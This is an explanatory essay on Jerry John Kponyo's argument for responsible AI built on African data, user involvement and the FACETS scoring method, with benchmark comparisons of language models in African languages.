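# Jerry John Kponyo's argument for responsible AI adapted to African contexts

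## Who Kponyo is and what he argues

Jerry John Kponyo is a Ghanaian electrical engineer and a professor at the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Kumasi. He directs the university's Responsible AI Lab (RAIL), which builds AI tools for health, farming and energy and teaches students to build them. Since 2022 he has argued, mostly in talks, that AI will serve Africans well only if developers build it on African data, design it with its users and attend to its ethics at every stage. He also argues, though he has developed the point less, that Africans should lead this work. In April 2025, according to a KNUST profile, he presented the draft of Ghana's National AI Strategy at a national consultation. The government launched the strategy a year later.

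### Career and institutions

Kponyo came to AI ethics from network engineering. For his doctorate, he applied AI to a traffic problem in vehicular ad hoc networks, in which cars pass data directly to one another. That detail comes from *Responsible AI & Ethics from an African Perspective with Prof. Jerry Kponyo* (IEAI, 2022), the notice for a lecture he gave at the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, part of the Technical University of Munich. From 2016 to 2019, he taught business intelligence as a visiting professor at ESIGELEC in France, according to New America's short biography, *Jerry John Kponyo*.

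At KNUST he headed the Electrical Engineering Department and then was dean of the Faculty of Electrical and Computer Engineering. By June 2022 he had become dean of the Quality Assurance and Planning Office, under the vice-chancellor. He still held that post in May 2025, when he spoke at the United Nations Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). According to ECOSOC's biography for the event, *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo*, he had published more than 80 articles and worked on the internet of things, intelligent systems and AI. That background may explain why he argues more from datasets and project stages than from moral theory.

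His public work on AI ethics began with the Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa), which the Munich institute and Kponyo's faculty founded in February 2020. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Ethik zusammenbringen* (2023), an article in the Munich university's research magazine, Faszination Forschung, names Kponyo as one of four founders, with Christoph Lütge, the institute's director; Caitlin Corrigan, its executive director; and Laud Ammah, a doctoral student. At the network's first online workshop, on 28 May 2020, Kponyo said that African nations could gain greatly from advances in AI, according to IEAI's *RAIN-Africa could not have been launched at a better time…*. In an IEAI review of the network's first year, he also said its members had to look at the ethical use of AI in the sub-region "so that people are not disadvantaged".

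Kponyo told a workshop of the German UNESCO Commission that experience from RAIN-Africa had helped the KNUST team win a grant of 1 million Canadian dollars to set up the Responsible AI Lab (RAIL), according to the lab's *RAIL KNUST Presents on Successful German-Africa AI Ethics Collaborations*. The lab was operating by April 2022, when KNUST reported on a RAIN-Africa workshop that Kponyo moderated with Corrigan. It belongs to Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a donor-funded programme that supports AI labs in Africa. By March 2023 RAIL had satellite labs in Senegal and Cape Verde and supporting labs in Germany, and Kponyo counted at least thirteen universities and organisations in the wider network, according to the lab's *AI Researchers And Practitioners Urged To Develop Afrocentric Datasets*.

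### Three terms

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that it is fair, accountable, transparent, safe and respectful of privacy. At the ECOSOC meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Kponyo summed it up as "people-centered AI", meaning AI that adds value to the lives of people and communities. His reasons for it are practical as well as moral. In Munich, he said that people trust and accept a system more readily when its developers must answer for what it does.

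An AI ethics framework is a published set of principles or checks for AI. Abraham Kuuku Sam and Philipp Olbrich, of the German development agency GIZ, describe two of the best-known frameworks in their introduction to *AI Ethics in Higher Education* (2023), a book that Kponyo edited with Corrigan, Lütge and Simon Atuah Asakipaam. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Sam and Olbrich find them vague and note that they are not binding, which also made them easy for other countries to endorse. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation in November 2021 that adds policy actions to its list of values. Some frameworks are as specific as a checklist, such as an Indian handbook for developers that includes a question on whether they know the source of their training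 data. A framework is "imported" when people outside Africa wrote it and others apply it in Africa. The label fits the OECD principles better than the UNESCO Recommendation, since African states are members of UNESCO.

Afrocentric data is Kponyo's term for data collected in Africa that reflects African people, languages, crops and conditions. It matters because most current AI models learn statistical patterns from examples and apply them to new cases. A model tends to make more mistakes on kinds of cases that were rare in its examples. A speech recogniser built on British and American voices will probably make mistakes with Ghanaian-accented English, so RAIL has collected recordings of that accent. This kind of error, when it falls more heavily on one group of people, is usually called representation bias.

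### The Munich lecture of June 2022

Kponyo brought these ideas together in a lecture titled "Responsible AI & Ethics from an African Perspective" at the Munich institute on 28 June 2022. The Responsible AI Lab published a summary. He began with how AI could help Africans in health, education, food production, transport and public services, then said the lack of Afrocentric data was a significant obstacle. He argued that Africans had to create their own datasets to get solutions that suit them and to avoid bias.

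He spent much of the lecture on why AI should be responsible, and listed the considerations he thought mattered from an African point of view. He called for policy frameworks to guide AI product development and wanted developers to take up ethical questions at the start of any project. He also wanted the public to learn what AI is, and minority groups to have a say while developers are still building. RAIL's role was to train local talent, with a focus on women.

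Nearly everything he would say over the next three years is already here in outline. He later added mostly emphasis and examples, saying more about the cost of AI, people with disabilities, farmers who see no reason to adopt a new tool, and government budgets.

### The argument in five premises

No published talk of Kponyo's runs through the case in order. Arranged as an argument, his statements come to five premises.

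1. Most of the data that trains AI comes from other continents. This stands almost word for word in the lab's summary of the Munich lecture, in a sentence with no "he said" attached, between two sentences that do credit him. It is very likely his point. The summary has no figure for it.

2. Systems that learn from such data work worse for Africans. Kponyo is less direct here. On 11 December 2023, in a keynote to the Black in AI workshop in New Orleans, he said that Afrocentric datasets were there to ensure "fair and accurate predictions and solutions that work for Africans", according to Responsible AI Lab's *AI Should Be Used for The Public Good*. That implies that other datasets often fail to. At ECOSOC on 6 May 2025 he put the matter generally: if data is not representative, "your solutions are going to heighten existing stereotypes". These are different harms, inaccuracy in one case and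 prejudice in the other. The comparison between Africans and everyone else is a reconstruction from both remarks.

3. African data and the early involvement of users repair much of this. He states each half outright, at different times. The call for African datasets dates from Munich. The case for users is clearest at ECOSOC, where he warned that if people are not at the table "at the design stage", developers will produce things that do not help them. He repeated the point at a UN forum on science and technology that week, adding that "you cannot design solutions in isolation and expect adoption", according to Responsible AI Lab's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo Advocates for Responsible and Inclusive AI* (2025). The word "much" is a reconstruction. He treats both remedies as necessary and never estimates how far they would go. Nor does he think them sufficient: at ECOSOC he listed data alongside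 reliable power and internet, computing capacity and skilled people.

4. Developers must check for responsibility at every stage, from conception to deployment. He states this outright, though mostly in other people's paraphrase. In Munich he asked for ethics from the start. At a masterclass in Accra he extended the demand to every stage, as the lab reported in Responsible AI Lab's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo shares insights on Ethical AI in Ghana*, a page without a date. At ECOSOC he described how the AI4D labs apply FACETS, their own scoring method, to whatever they develop, so that a low score on some principle tells the team where to look harder.

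5. Africans should therefore lead in making the data, the checks and the rules. Only the part about data is explicit in the Munich summary. For rules, the nearest dated statement is from March 2022, when he urged Ghana to "lead the Fourth Industrial Revolution in the sub-region" and called for a national expert group on AI and a mechanism to oversee implementation, according to the KNUST profile. That is an appeal to one country. The general claim, and above all the "therefore", is a reconstruction.

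Two of the steps depend on an assumption that Kponyo doesn't state. Foreign data makes a system worse for Africans only where African conditions differ in ways that affect the task. A model trained abroad to sort machine parts may work well in Africa, while one that transcribes speech may not. IEAI's description of the network, *Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa)*, comes close to stating the assumption. It gives the founding partners' view that AI interacts with its surroundings, so the same technology can have different effects where culture, politics and environment differ.

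The step to African leadership is harder to justify. A foreign company could pay for data collection in Ghana, consult Ghanaian farmers and test its product at every stage, and so satisfy the first four premises without giving up control. Kponyo's best reply is his argument to ECOSOC that help from development partners is welcome but cannot last, and that governments must set aside funds every year for infrastructure, data, computing and talent. This gives African governments a reason to pay, and funders usually get some say in what they fund, but it doesn't show that African-led AI would be fairer.

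Kponyo sees leadership as working with others. In New Orleans he asked governments, donors and institutions to work together to gather Afrocentric data. At the German UNESCO workshop he said that the ethical problems of AI are global and that partnerships are the way to make ethics a permanent part of the field. He ended his remarks at ECOSOC by saying that a lesson of the pandemic was that "no one is an island".

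### His position on foreign ethics frameworks

Kponyo objects to data from elsewhere and to systems that developers build without asking the people who will use them. He is not known to have criticized a named foreign framework in detail, in a signed article or a talk, so the record does not support reading his argument as a critique of Western AI ethics.

At ECOSOC, Kponyo said, "Globally, several frameworks have been rolled out, but who is using them?" His objection is that the frameworks go unused, and it would apply equally to an African framework. He then presented FACETS as a way to put principles into practice. Earlier in the session, he had taken his list of what AI needs from a UN advisory body's reports, which suggests that he does not distrust international guidance.

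His lab also draws on outside standards. At the April 2022 workshop, RAIL's programmes coordinator, Henry Nunoo-Mensah, recommended judging AI systems against both FACETS and ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility. At the Accra masterclass, a German panellist, Thomas Vogele, praised the European Union's AI Act, and the lab's report of the session contains no objection from Kponyo.

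Some people around Kponyo take sharper positions. In the book he co-edited, Emmanuel Goffi objects to the dominance of Western thought in AI ethics and asks for a cross-cultural approach. Gadosey Pius Kwao, Deborah Dormah Kanubala and Belona Sonna say general principles such as UNESCO's are a good starting point but must be adapted to each context. Tapo, Traoré and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Intelligence in Africa*, argue that no single ethics fits everyone, even within the continent. Kponyo may agree with some or all of this, but he is not named as an author of any chapter in the book, and editing a chapter is weak evidence that he shares its view.

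### The state of the record

Most of what the public knows of Kponyo's views comes from short news items by his own lab and university. The Munich summary covers a lecture and discussion scheduled for ninety minutes in fewer than 400 words. The institute warned in its notice that it might film the event, but no recording has surfaced. The reports of his talks include no audience questions or objections, so there is little sign of how he answers criticism. The university profile is openly admiring and compares him to John the Baptist.

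Outlets carrying the same story often share a text, so additional reports add little. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline used the same quotations as the lab in its report on the New Orleans keynote, and KNUST (2025) ran the lab's account of the UN science forum nearly verbatim.

Kponyo's ECOSOC speech is the only one that can be compared with reports of it, and they mostly keep his meaning but often change his wording. In the transcript, he says that AI solutions "are as good as the data with which your models are trained". KNUST's report quotes this as "Your AI is only as good as your data". Its closing quotation, about growing AI together responsibly, also condenses a longer and looser remark. The Responsible AI Lab's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo advocates for Inclusive AI Foundations* reports that he asked for an "AI fund", but in the transcript he asks for yearly budget allocations.

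The transcript also has faults. Speech-recognition software produced it, the UN does not treat it as an official record, and it mistranscribes FACETS as the "fastest framework". It is still the closest source to Kponyo's own words, so his views on users, checks and unused frameworks are better supported than his claims about where AI's data comes from. Those claims depend on the lab's phrasing, and even the lab's direct quotations are safer to read as close paraphrase.

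## African data and languages: the case and the objections

Other researchers have measured much of what Kponyo says about data, so the evidence for his claims is not limited to reports of his talks. Most of their tests used models from 2024 and 2025. The best models of late 2026 do much better in some African languages, which complicates his argument.

### How missing data becomes unequal performance

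A speech recogniser for English, for example, learns to turn speech into text from recordings paired with correct transcripts. During training, software compares the recogniser's output with the transcripts and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce errors. Problems arise because this makes errors rarer on average over all the recordings, but not necessarily in every recording.

Suppose that 99% of the recordings are British or American and 1% are Ghanaian, and that partway through training the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for the first group and 30% for the second. The average error is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 5.25%. Halving the error on Ghanaian speech would lower that average by 0.15 points, which is less than the reduction of about 0.2 points from cutting the British and American error from 5% to 4.8%.

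Many Ghanaians pronounce "ship" and "sheep" almost alike. A recogniser trained on few examples of this has to use context to choose between the words, but it learned which contexts are likely from mostly foreign speech. If a farming app uses the transcript as input, one wrong word can produce wrong advice. The developers may never notice, because if their test recordings have the same 99-to-1 mix, the product passes with an error rate of 5.25%.

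Ajao (2026), in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI*, cites earlier research that found this pattern in commercial speech recognisers, which did significantly worse on non-dominant accents and dialects. Adding Ghanaian recordings gives Ghanaian speech more weight in the average. It also lets developers measure the error for Ghanaians separately, which takes far fewer recordings.

### Kponyo's case

In his Black in AI keynote on 11 December 2023, Kponyo argued for collecting Afrocentric data, saying it makes predictions fair and accurate and "prevents social biases and provides trustworthiness and confidence in the AI models", according to the Responsible AI Lab. The speech example supports the claim about accuracy, but it gives weaker support to the claims about bias and trust. A dataset of Ghanaian voices can still contain Ghanaian prejudices, and people may distrust an accurate system for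 good reasons, such as what its owner does with their recordings.

He illustrated the keynote with RAIL's own projects, including a detector for rare diseases and a plant disease detector that suggests remedies in farmers' languages.

Kponyo applied the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at the 54th annual conference of the Ghana Institution of Engineering in Accra. MyJoyOnline paraphrased him as saying that most of the data used to train models comes from Western sources, and that this creates bias and a lack of inclusion. The reporter attributes the claim to him directly, which the Munich summary does not.

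At RAIL's 2023 conference, Kponyo's KNUST colleague Emmanuel Ahene said that if he built a model on American data and used it in Africa, "I'm not going to be getting very useful results", MyJoyOnline reported. That is too strong as a general rule, and Kponyo's own statements are milder.

Kponyo has also made the argument in print, in a Comment article with Kemausuor, Eric Tutu Tchao, Henry Nunoo-Mensah and Rachel Yayra Adjoe. They call a lack of quality data a key challenge for the growth of AI in Africa. They extend the argument beyond language by looking at datasets in agriculture, health and energy, and they argue for data that reflects African experience.

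Data is scarcer in some of those three fields than in others. GIZ's *Africa-relevant open datasets* (2025) lists 180 datasets, which the agency picked from more than 500 for their usefulness to AI developers. Agriculture has 56 and health 28, while environment and energy together have 12. GIZ did not try to count every dataset, but energy seems to have the least data of the three.

### What it takes to collect the data

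RAIL's crop disease tool helps show why good data is scarce. A typical program of this kind compares a photograph of a leaf with the diseases in its training set. If a disease is missing from the set, the program can only name a different one, and the farmer may buy the wrong treatment. Foreign photographs will not help if the disease is rare abroad.

At the Accra masterclass, Kponyo said the tool required extensive fieldwork to collect images from farms across Ghana, according to the Responsible AI Lab. Covering different regions and dialects took more time, and the data had to be verified several times, then cleaned and processed. He added that AI is still new in Ghana, which makes it hard to convince people to invest in data collection. The problem is circular, because without the data, the tools will not be good enough to attract the users who would justify the investment.

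RAIL's recordings of Ghanaian-accented English also have to cover a range of accents, which the lab notes vary with a speaker's ethnic background. If most of the recordings came from students in Kumasi, speakers from the north could in turn be underrepresented. The lab says that diverse data minimises the risk of bias, but its report includes no error rates for any group of speakers.

The African Languages Hub of Masakhane, a pan-African community of language technology researchers, aims to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, or 25,000 hours in all (Chair, 2026). Chenai Chair, who leads the hub, says in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* that 500 hours are enough to adapt a model until it gets roughly one word in ten wrong. That would be accurate enough for searching a radio archive, but not for use in a clinic.

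### The gap in 2024 and 2025 models

African languages make up a tiny share of the text available for training. FineWeb2 is a widely used collection of more than 4 billion web documents. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that, excluding English, Russian accounts for 13.3% of the collection and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. On Wikipedia, 53 African languages together account for less than 5% of the articles.

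These figures measure how much text is in each language, while Kponyo's claim is about where data comes from. A Ghanaian newspaper written in English is counted under English, so the share of text from Africa must be larger than the share in African languages. GIZ repeats an estimate that 2% of the world's AI training data comes from Africa. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because AI companies rarely publish a full account of what they train on.

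For *AfroBench*, Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025) assembled 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. The tasks range from sorting news by topic to translation and school mathematics. They tested ten open models, which anyone can download, and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. To compare with English, they used a smaller version with seven tasks and 14 African languages. Azime and colleagues later published scores on it for newer models.

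| Model | English | African languages (average) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |

The first four rows come from Ojo and colleagues and the last two from Azime and colleagues. The gap depends heavily on the task. GPT-4o lost about 6 points when sorting texts by topic and more than 31 on mathematics problems. In their introduction, Ojo and colleagues put GPT-4o's overall gap at more than 25 points, but it is 19 in their detailed scores.

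Ojo and colleagues found that models did best in Swahili and worst in Wolof. They estimate that the web has over 2.4 gigabytes of text in Swahili and 5 megabytes in Wolof, but the difference in scores could have other causes. Their comparison with fine-tuned models, which developers train further on examples of one task, is better evidence for Kponyo's remedy. Where such examples existed in African languages, the far smaller fine-tuned models beat the large general ones by about 11.5 points on average.

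Training on extra African text without targeting a particular task helped much less. LLaMaX, a version of Llama 3 8B with further training in 100 languages, scored 1.4 points higher than the original. AfroLlama, which developers adapted to five African languages and English, scored 19.3 across the whole benchmark, against 28.6 for the original. Most of the test languages were not among its five, but the drop still suggests that adaptation can make a model worse.

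Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We?*, covered far more languages. Their benchmark, Sahara, has 30 datasets, 16 tasks and 517 African languages. They tested 13 models on samples of 600 items per task. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 38.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o averaged 36.9. Sahara has no comparable English scores, so it doesn't measure the gap between English and African languages.

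The study is more useful for showing where data is missing. Only 45 of the 517 languages have more than one dataset. For the other 472, the only test is whether a model can identify the language of a text, and GPT-4o did so about 21% of the time. Adebara and colleagues blame government policy, because languages with official status get schools, newspapers and broadcasts, which produce data. Ghana recognises ten of its 73 indigenous languages for institutional use. The explanation is plausible, but official languages also tend to have more speakers, and the study does not separate the two effects.

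### Has the gap narrowed?

Going by the table, the gap between English and African languages has narrowed a little from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, mainly because the English score fell by four points. The average in African languages rose by only one point.

Language models' scores in Swahili and Yoruba have moved closer to their English scores. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. An earlier version of the page put Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, at 89.5% and 78.9%. The older figures come from a different translation of the questions, so the two sets are not strictly comparable, but the change of translation is unlikely to explain all of the nearly 20-point gain in Yoruba.

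The improvement is uneven. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, reaches 97.7% in French but only 87.0% in Yoruba. People who can't afford the best model therefore still get worse service in Yoruba, and Kponyo has long worried about the cost of AI. Swahili and Yoruba are also among the African languages with the most data, and Anthropic's list has no language native to Ghana. Smaller languages also get less testing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) notes that no earlier study had systematically compared several current commercial models on both languages.

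Exam questions also leave out much of what Kponyo means by African conditions. Researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, built a test called Afri-MCQA from about 8,000 question-and-answer pairs about images from 13 African countries. The images show things such as a Ugandan snack brand or a Kenyan monument. Each question comes in English and a local language, as text and as speech. Most of today's models cannot answer such questions in African languages, according to MBZUAI's *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa* (2026).

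*Afri-MCQA* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the better models, lost only 2.4 points on the text version of the cultural questions when they were asked in an African language instead of English. On two tests that translate general material, it lost 10 to 13 points. But even in English it scored only 78.7% on the cultural questions, against 89.7% and 94% on the general tests. The tests may differ in difficulty, but the model still seems to lack knowledge about Africa as well as practice in African languages, and translating American text into Yoruba would not supply that knowledge. This is good evidence for Afrocentric data in Kponyo's full sense.

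His second premise, that AI works worse for Africans, no longer holds for the best models when they answer exam questions in Swahili and Yoruba. Anthropic does not explain what closed the gap. If general improvements closed most of it, with little new African text, large data collections may matter less for the bigger languages than he assumed. They would matter just as much for the hundreds of languages with almost nothing online, and for crops and diseases that nobody has photographed.

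### Moorosi's objection

The computer scientist Nyalleng Moorosi agrees that AI serves Africans badly but doubts that better data will fix this. In *Better data sets won't solve the problem*, published in Nature on 12 December, Moorosi (2024) says that language models from big technology companies consistently underperform in African languages. The rest of the title reads "we need AI for Africa to be developed in Africa".

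Other researchers give reasons for thinking so. Some errors come from the design of the tools. Before training, software splits text into pieces called tokens, and Ajao argues that the standard methods suit European languages. One method splits "I bought a black cap" into five whole words, but it splits the same sentence in Yoruba into seven pieces, breaking up the words for "cap" and "black". In Hausa, programs that pick out people's names often treat a title such as Alhaji as part of the name. Ajao concludes that name-recognition errors in Amharic, Hausa and Igbo come mainly from wrong assumptions about language, not from a shortage of data. The paper gives few figures, but its examples are convincing. They show a need for people who know the languages, though those people could work outside Africa.

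Another objection concerns control. According to Data & Society's *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, an extractive relationship with foreign technology powers holds African AI back. On that view, an open Ghanaian dataset could deepen the dependence, since a foreign company could train on it for free and sell the product back to Ghanaians. Tech Policy Press' *The multilingual AI gap is not closing it is being rebranded* questions whether closing the data gap will lead to inclusion. It cites a 2026 test in which safeguards against harmful requests held in English but weakened sharply in other languages, a problem that accuracy scores do not reveal.

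Kponyo answers part of this. He told the engineers in Accra that AI needs infrastructure and talent as well as data. RAIL was already tasked with training local people when Moorosi wrote, and it builds its tools in Kumasi. He does not hold the view criticized in the article's title, that better datasets are enough.

Kponyo has said much less about who should own the results. He wants Afrocentric data in large language models, but foreign companies own most of the widely used ones. Giving those companies Ghanaian data would meet his request but not Moorosi's demand. His New Orleans call for joint data collection, as the lab reported it, set no conditions on who could use the data.

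The newest scores weaken Moorosi's objection where it concerns accuracy, because an American company's model now does nearly as well in Yoruba as in English on at least one test. Specialising in African languages also doesn't guarantee better results. On the smaller AfroBench test, Lugha-Llama, a model specialised in African languages, averaged 21.0 in those languages, while Google's Gemma 2 9B, which is about the same size, averaged 39.6. Lugha-Llama scored only 31.3 in English, so the test's format may have lowered its scores. Moorosi's objection is stronger where it concerns control, which higher scores don't address.

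### The claim about jobs

In 2025 Kponyo extended his point about data to jobs. Answering an audience question at an Africa Education Trust Fund conference, he said the fear about AI and jobs was "not accurate because machines are limited by the data they are exposed to", according to the Responsible AI Lab's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo Presents a Pedagogy Shift for Africa*.

Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a machine can replace a clerk by doing work that its training data covers well, and a lot of office work is like that. The premise is also false in the sense he needs. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model could not have copied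 the answer from its training data, because nobody had found it. By July, the AI model Fable had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found the counterexample.

Training data still shapes what a model does well, and the case for Afrocentric data needs only that weaker claim.

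Kponyo also told the audience that humans use less than 10% of what they are capable of. He gave no source for the figure, and it is not evidence about jobs, because an employer can still choose a cheaper machine when people have unused ability. He said in the same session that AI can raise productivity by at least 40%. If so, an employer could either produce more or employ fewer people.

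## What adapting AI ethics to Africa means: principles, inclusion and a score

Better data can make AI more accurate for Africans, but Kponyo also wants developers to hold AI to ethical standards that suit African circumstances. Writers who ask for "adapted" AI ethics can mean quite different things.

### Three meanings of "adapted"

Some people who favor adapting AI ethics to Africa want different values. Where families make important decisions together, people may reject a principle that gives every decision to the individual. Others want to keep the usual values and fit them to local conditions, for example by testing speech recognition for fairness with Ghanaian accents in Ghana and Scottish accents in Scotland. A third group cares about who decides. Even if an African committee adopted the OECD's principles word for word, that would still be a change, because the committee could amend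 them later.

These demands can differ widely on privacy. If adaptation means adopting different values, a village might hold collective rights over data about its residents. If it means fitting the usual values to local conditions, a clinic might explain its data policy aloud in Twi to patients who cannot read a consent form. If it means changing who decides, what matters is whether Ghanaians or foreigners write the policy, whatever it contains.

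Kponyo mostly argues for fitting shared values to local conditions, and has said little to suggest that Africans need different ones. In their Comment article, he and his colleagues likewise ask for African data, not new principles. On privacy, MyJoyOnline quoted him as wanting protection for users "to ensure trust and reduce harm", which reflects the usual view of privacy as something each user has. He also wants to change who decides, at least within a project, since he asks developers to involve users early.

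### The principles he listed in 2022

In Munich, Kponyo listed what responsible AI involves "from an African lens", in the Responsible AI Lab's paraphrase. The table sets his list beside the matching principles from UNESCO and the OECD. The last column shows how many of 84 sets of AI guidelines include the nearest principle, based on University of Edinburgh course slides that summarise a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena.

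| Kponyo, 2022 | UNESCO, 2021 | OECD, 2019 | Share of 84 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and equity | Fairness and non-discrimination | Human-centred values and fairness | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | 87% |
| Accountability and safety | Responsibility and accountability; safety and security | Accountability; robustness, security and safety | 71% (accountability) |
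| Data privacy and governance | Right to privacy, and data protection | Part of human-centred values | 56% |
| Social and environmental impact | Sustainability | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | 17% (sustainability) |

Nothing on his list is distinctively African. Its wording is closest to the seven requirements that a European Commission expert group published in 2019, which include "privacy and data governance" and "societal and environmental well-being". His main omission is the first of the seven, human agency and oversight. He also leaves out solidarity, which only 7% of the guidelines mention. African writers on AI ethics often start from Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become fully human through their ties to others, and solidarity is the item closest to it.

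The lab recorded only the headings, so Kponyo may have said more about Africa under them in the lecture. The AI4D programme also works from shared principles. According to AI4D's *Responsible AI Collaborators Initiative*, the framework its advisers use with innovators follows UNESCO's Recommendation.

### Users, disabled people and cost

Kponyo's emphasis is more distinctive. On 7 May 2025 he spoke at the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation, in a session on making AI accessible and inclusive. According to the Responsible AI Lab, he said "We cannot approach AI as a black box" and asked developers to be more open so that users would trust them.

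He told the forum that 1.2 billion people, 15% of the world's population, live with disabilities, and that most AI products ignore their needs. The World Health Organization currently estimates 1.3 billion. RAIL's *Inclusion of Persons with Disability in AI Innovation* attributes the same figure, and some of the same sentences, to the ECOSOC meeting a day earlier, so it is uncertain which remarks come from which event.

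Kponyo wants disabled people involved from the design stage. Some accessibility problems are hard to fix later. Developers can add captions to a finished farming app in an afternoon, but if its speech recogniser fails for people with slurred speech, they need to collect new recordings and retrain it, and by then they may have spent the budget.

Discussing smallholder farmers, Kponyo argued, "If end-users don't see tangible benefits, they won't embrace AI." That is plausible, but his further claim that people will not adopt products designed in isolation is too strong. Emmanuel Goffi, in the 2023 book that Kponyo co-edited, cites figures showing more mobile phone subscriptions than people in both southern and northern Africa, and very few of those subscribers helped design a phone. Kponyo's other reason for inclusion, that technology widens inequality when it ignores some groups, applies even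 to products that sell well.

Other participants at the forum shared his view. The co-chairs' summary in the United Nations' *Multi-stakeholder forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) recommends co-designing AI with young people, women, Indigenous peoples, disabled people and small firms, but does not attribute the idea to any of the 95 speakers.

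Kponyo also returns to the theme of cost. "We should not be driven by profits when deploying AI solutions," he said in New Orleans in 2023, according to MyJoyOnline, and he asked for cheaper products that are still effective and reliable. At ECOSOC he warned that expensive AI could create a "class system", the Responsible AI Lab reported. Published frameworks usually treat affordability as a detail of fairness, if they mention it at all. For Kponyo it is almost a separate principle, because an accurate crop tool that only large farms can afford leaves small farms further behind. He has not explained how a company could put the public good first and stay in business, a problem that a donor-funded lab does not face until its grant ends.

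### The mini-grid and the partner-violence app

At the Accra masterclass, Kponyo illustrated ethical practice with RAIL projects, including the crop disease tool and two others that are harder tests of his ideas.

A mini-grid is a small electricity network that serves one community, often without a link to the national grid. The Responsible AI Lab (RAIL) says it planned an AI-driven mini-grid for an island and asked residents for their views before putting it in place. The team also got permission from the Ministry of Energy and local leaders. Consultation matters here because someone has to decide what to switch off when power runs short, and data alone can't settle that choice. An engineer in Kumasi might protect household lighting, while the islanders might prefer to keep a clinic's refrigerator or a fish store running.

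The lab does not report what the islanders asked for, whether the design changed as a result, or whether they could have refused. Asking for views before installation falls short of co-design, in which users help define the problem. Permission from local leaders does not mean that everyone they speak for consented.

The other project is an app for victims of intimate partner violence, who can hide it on their phones and log in anonymously. Most privacy protection guards against companies and hackers, but the person who threatens these users may live with them and know how to unlock the phone. Encrypting the data on RAIL's servers would not help a woman whose partner sees the icon. The value is ordinary privacy, but what it requires depends on the users' circumstances, which are not unique to Africa.

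If users are anonymous, however, the developers cannot easily check whether the app works as well for rural women as for women in Accra, or follow up when it fails. Confidentiality can therefore conflict with fairness and accountability, and a scoring method needs a way to handle such conflicts.

### How FACETS works

FACETS scores an AI project on fairness, accountability, confidentiality, ethics, transparency and safety. According to RAIL, Kponyo presented it at Georgia Tech on 7 October 2022 and credited it to RAIL, the University of Dodoma in Tanzania and a lab in Burkina Faso. He mentioned it alongside older frameworks such as FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), to which FACETS adds confidentiality and safety. Three of the six qualities also appear in David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide from Britain's Alan Turing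 Institute, so the new part of FACETS is the scoring.

Assessors score a project at four stages, and RAIL gives the weights as 30% for "envision", 20% for data, 25% for model and 25% for deployment. The envision stage covers defining the problem and involving stakeholders. Giving it the most weight fits Kponyo's belief that users should be involved early. It is odd that data has the least weight, since he often names it as the main obstacle.

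RAIL's accounts do not give a formula for the total, but the natural reading is that it is a weighted sum. On that reading, a project that does well until deployment would score as follows.

| Stage | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envision | 30% | 90 | 27.0 |
| Data | 20% | 90 | 18.0 |
| Model | 25% | 90 | 22.5 |
| Deployment | 25% | 20 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 72.5 |

Suppose this is the partner-violence app, and its deployment score is 20 because it sends notifications to the locked screen. Those notifications could get someone hurt, yet the total of 72.5 looks respectable. Even a deployment score of zero would leave a total of 75 if the other stages were perfect. Within a stage, good documentation could likewise make up for unfair results if assessors average the six qualities.

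A team can find its weak points from the stage scores, without a total. The risk comes from the badges developers get, which are green if a project meets ethical standards and red if it needs improvement. RAIL's *AI4D Network of Labs Workshop on FACETS Framework* describes these badges but does not give the pass mark. If 70 were enough, the unsafe app would get a green badge. Either a minimum score for every stage or a red badge for any serious safety failure, whatever the total, would prevent this.

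The workshop report gives a few real scores. A finished project called Afropalm got 80% for envision and 92% for data, which would be worth 24 + 18.4 = 42.4 of the 50 points available for those stages. The report leaves out Afropalm's scores for model and deployment, so the project's total could be anything from 42.4 to 92.4. Another project, I-SEE, was "still in the Envision stage at 68%", which could be a score or a measure of progress.

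### Who scores, and does a number help?

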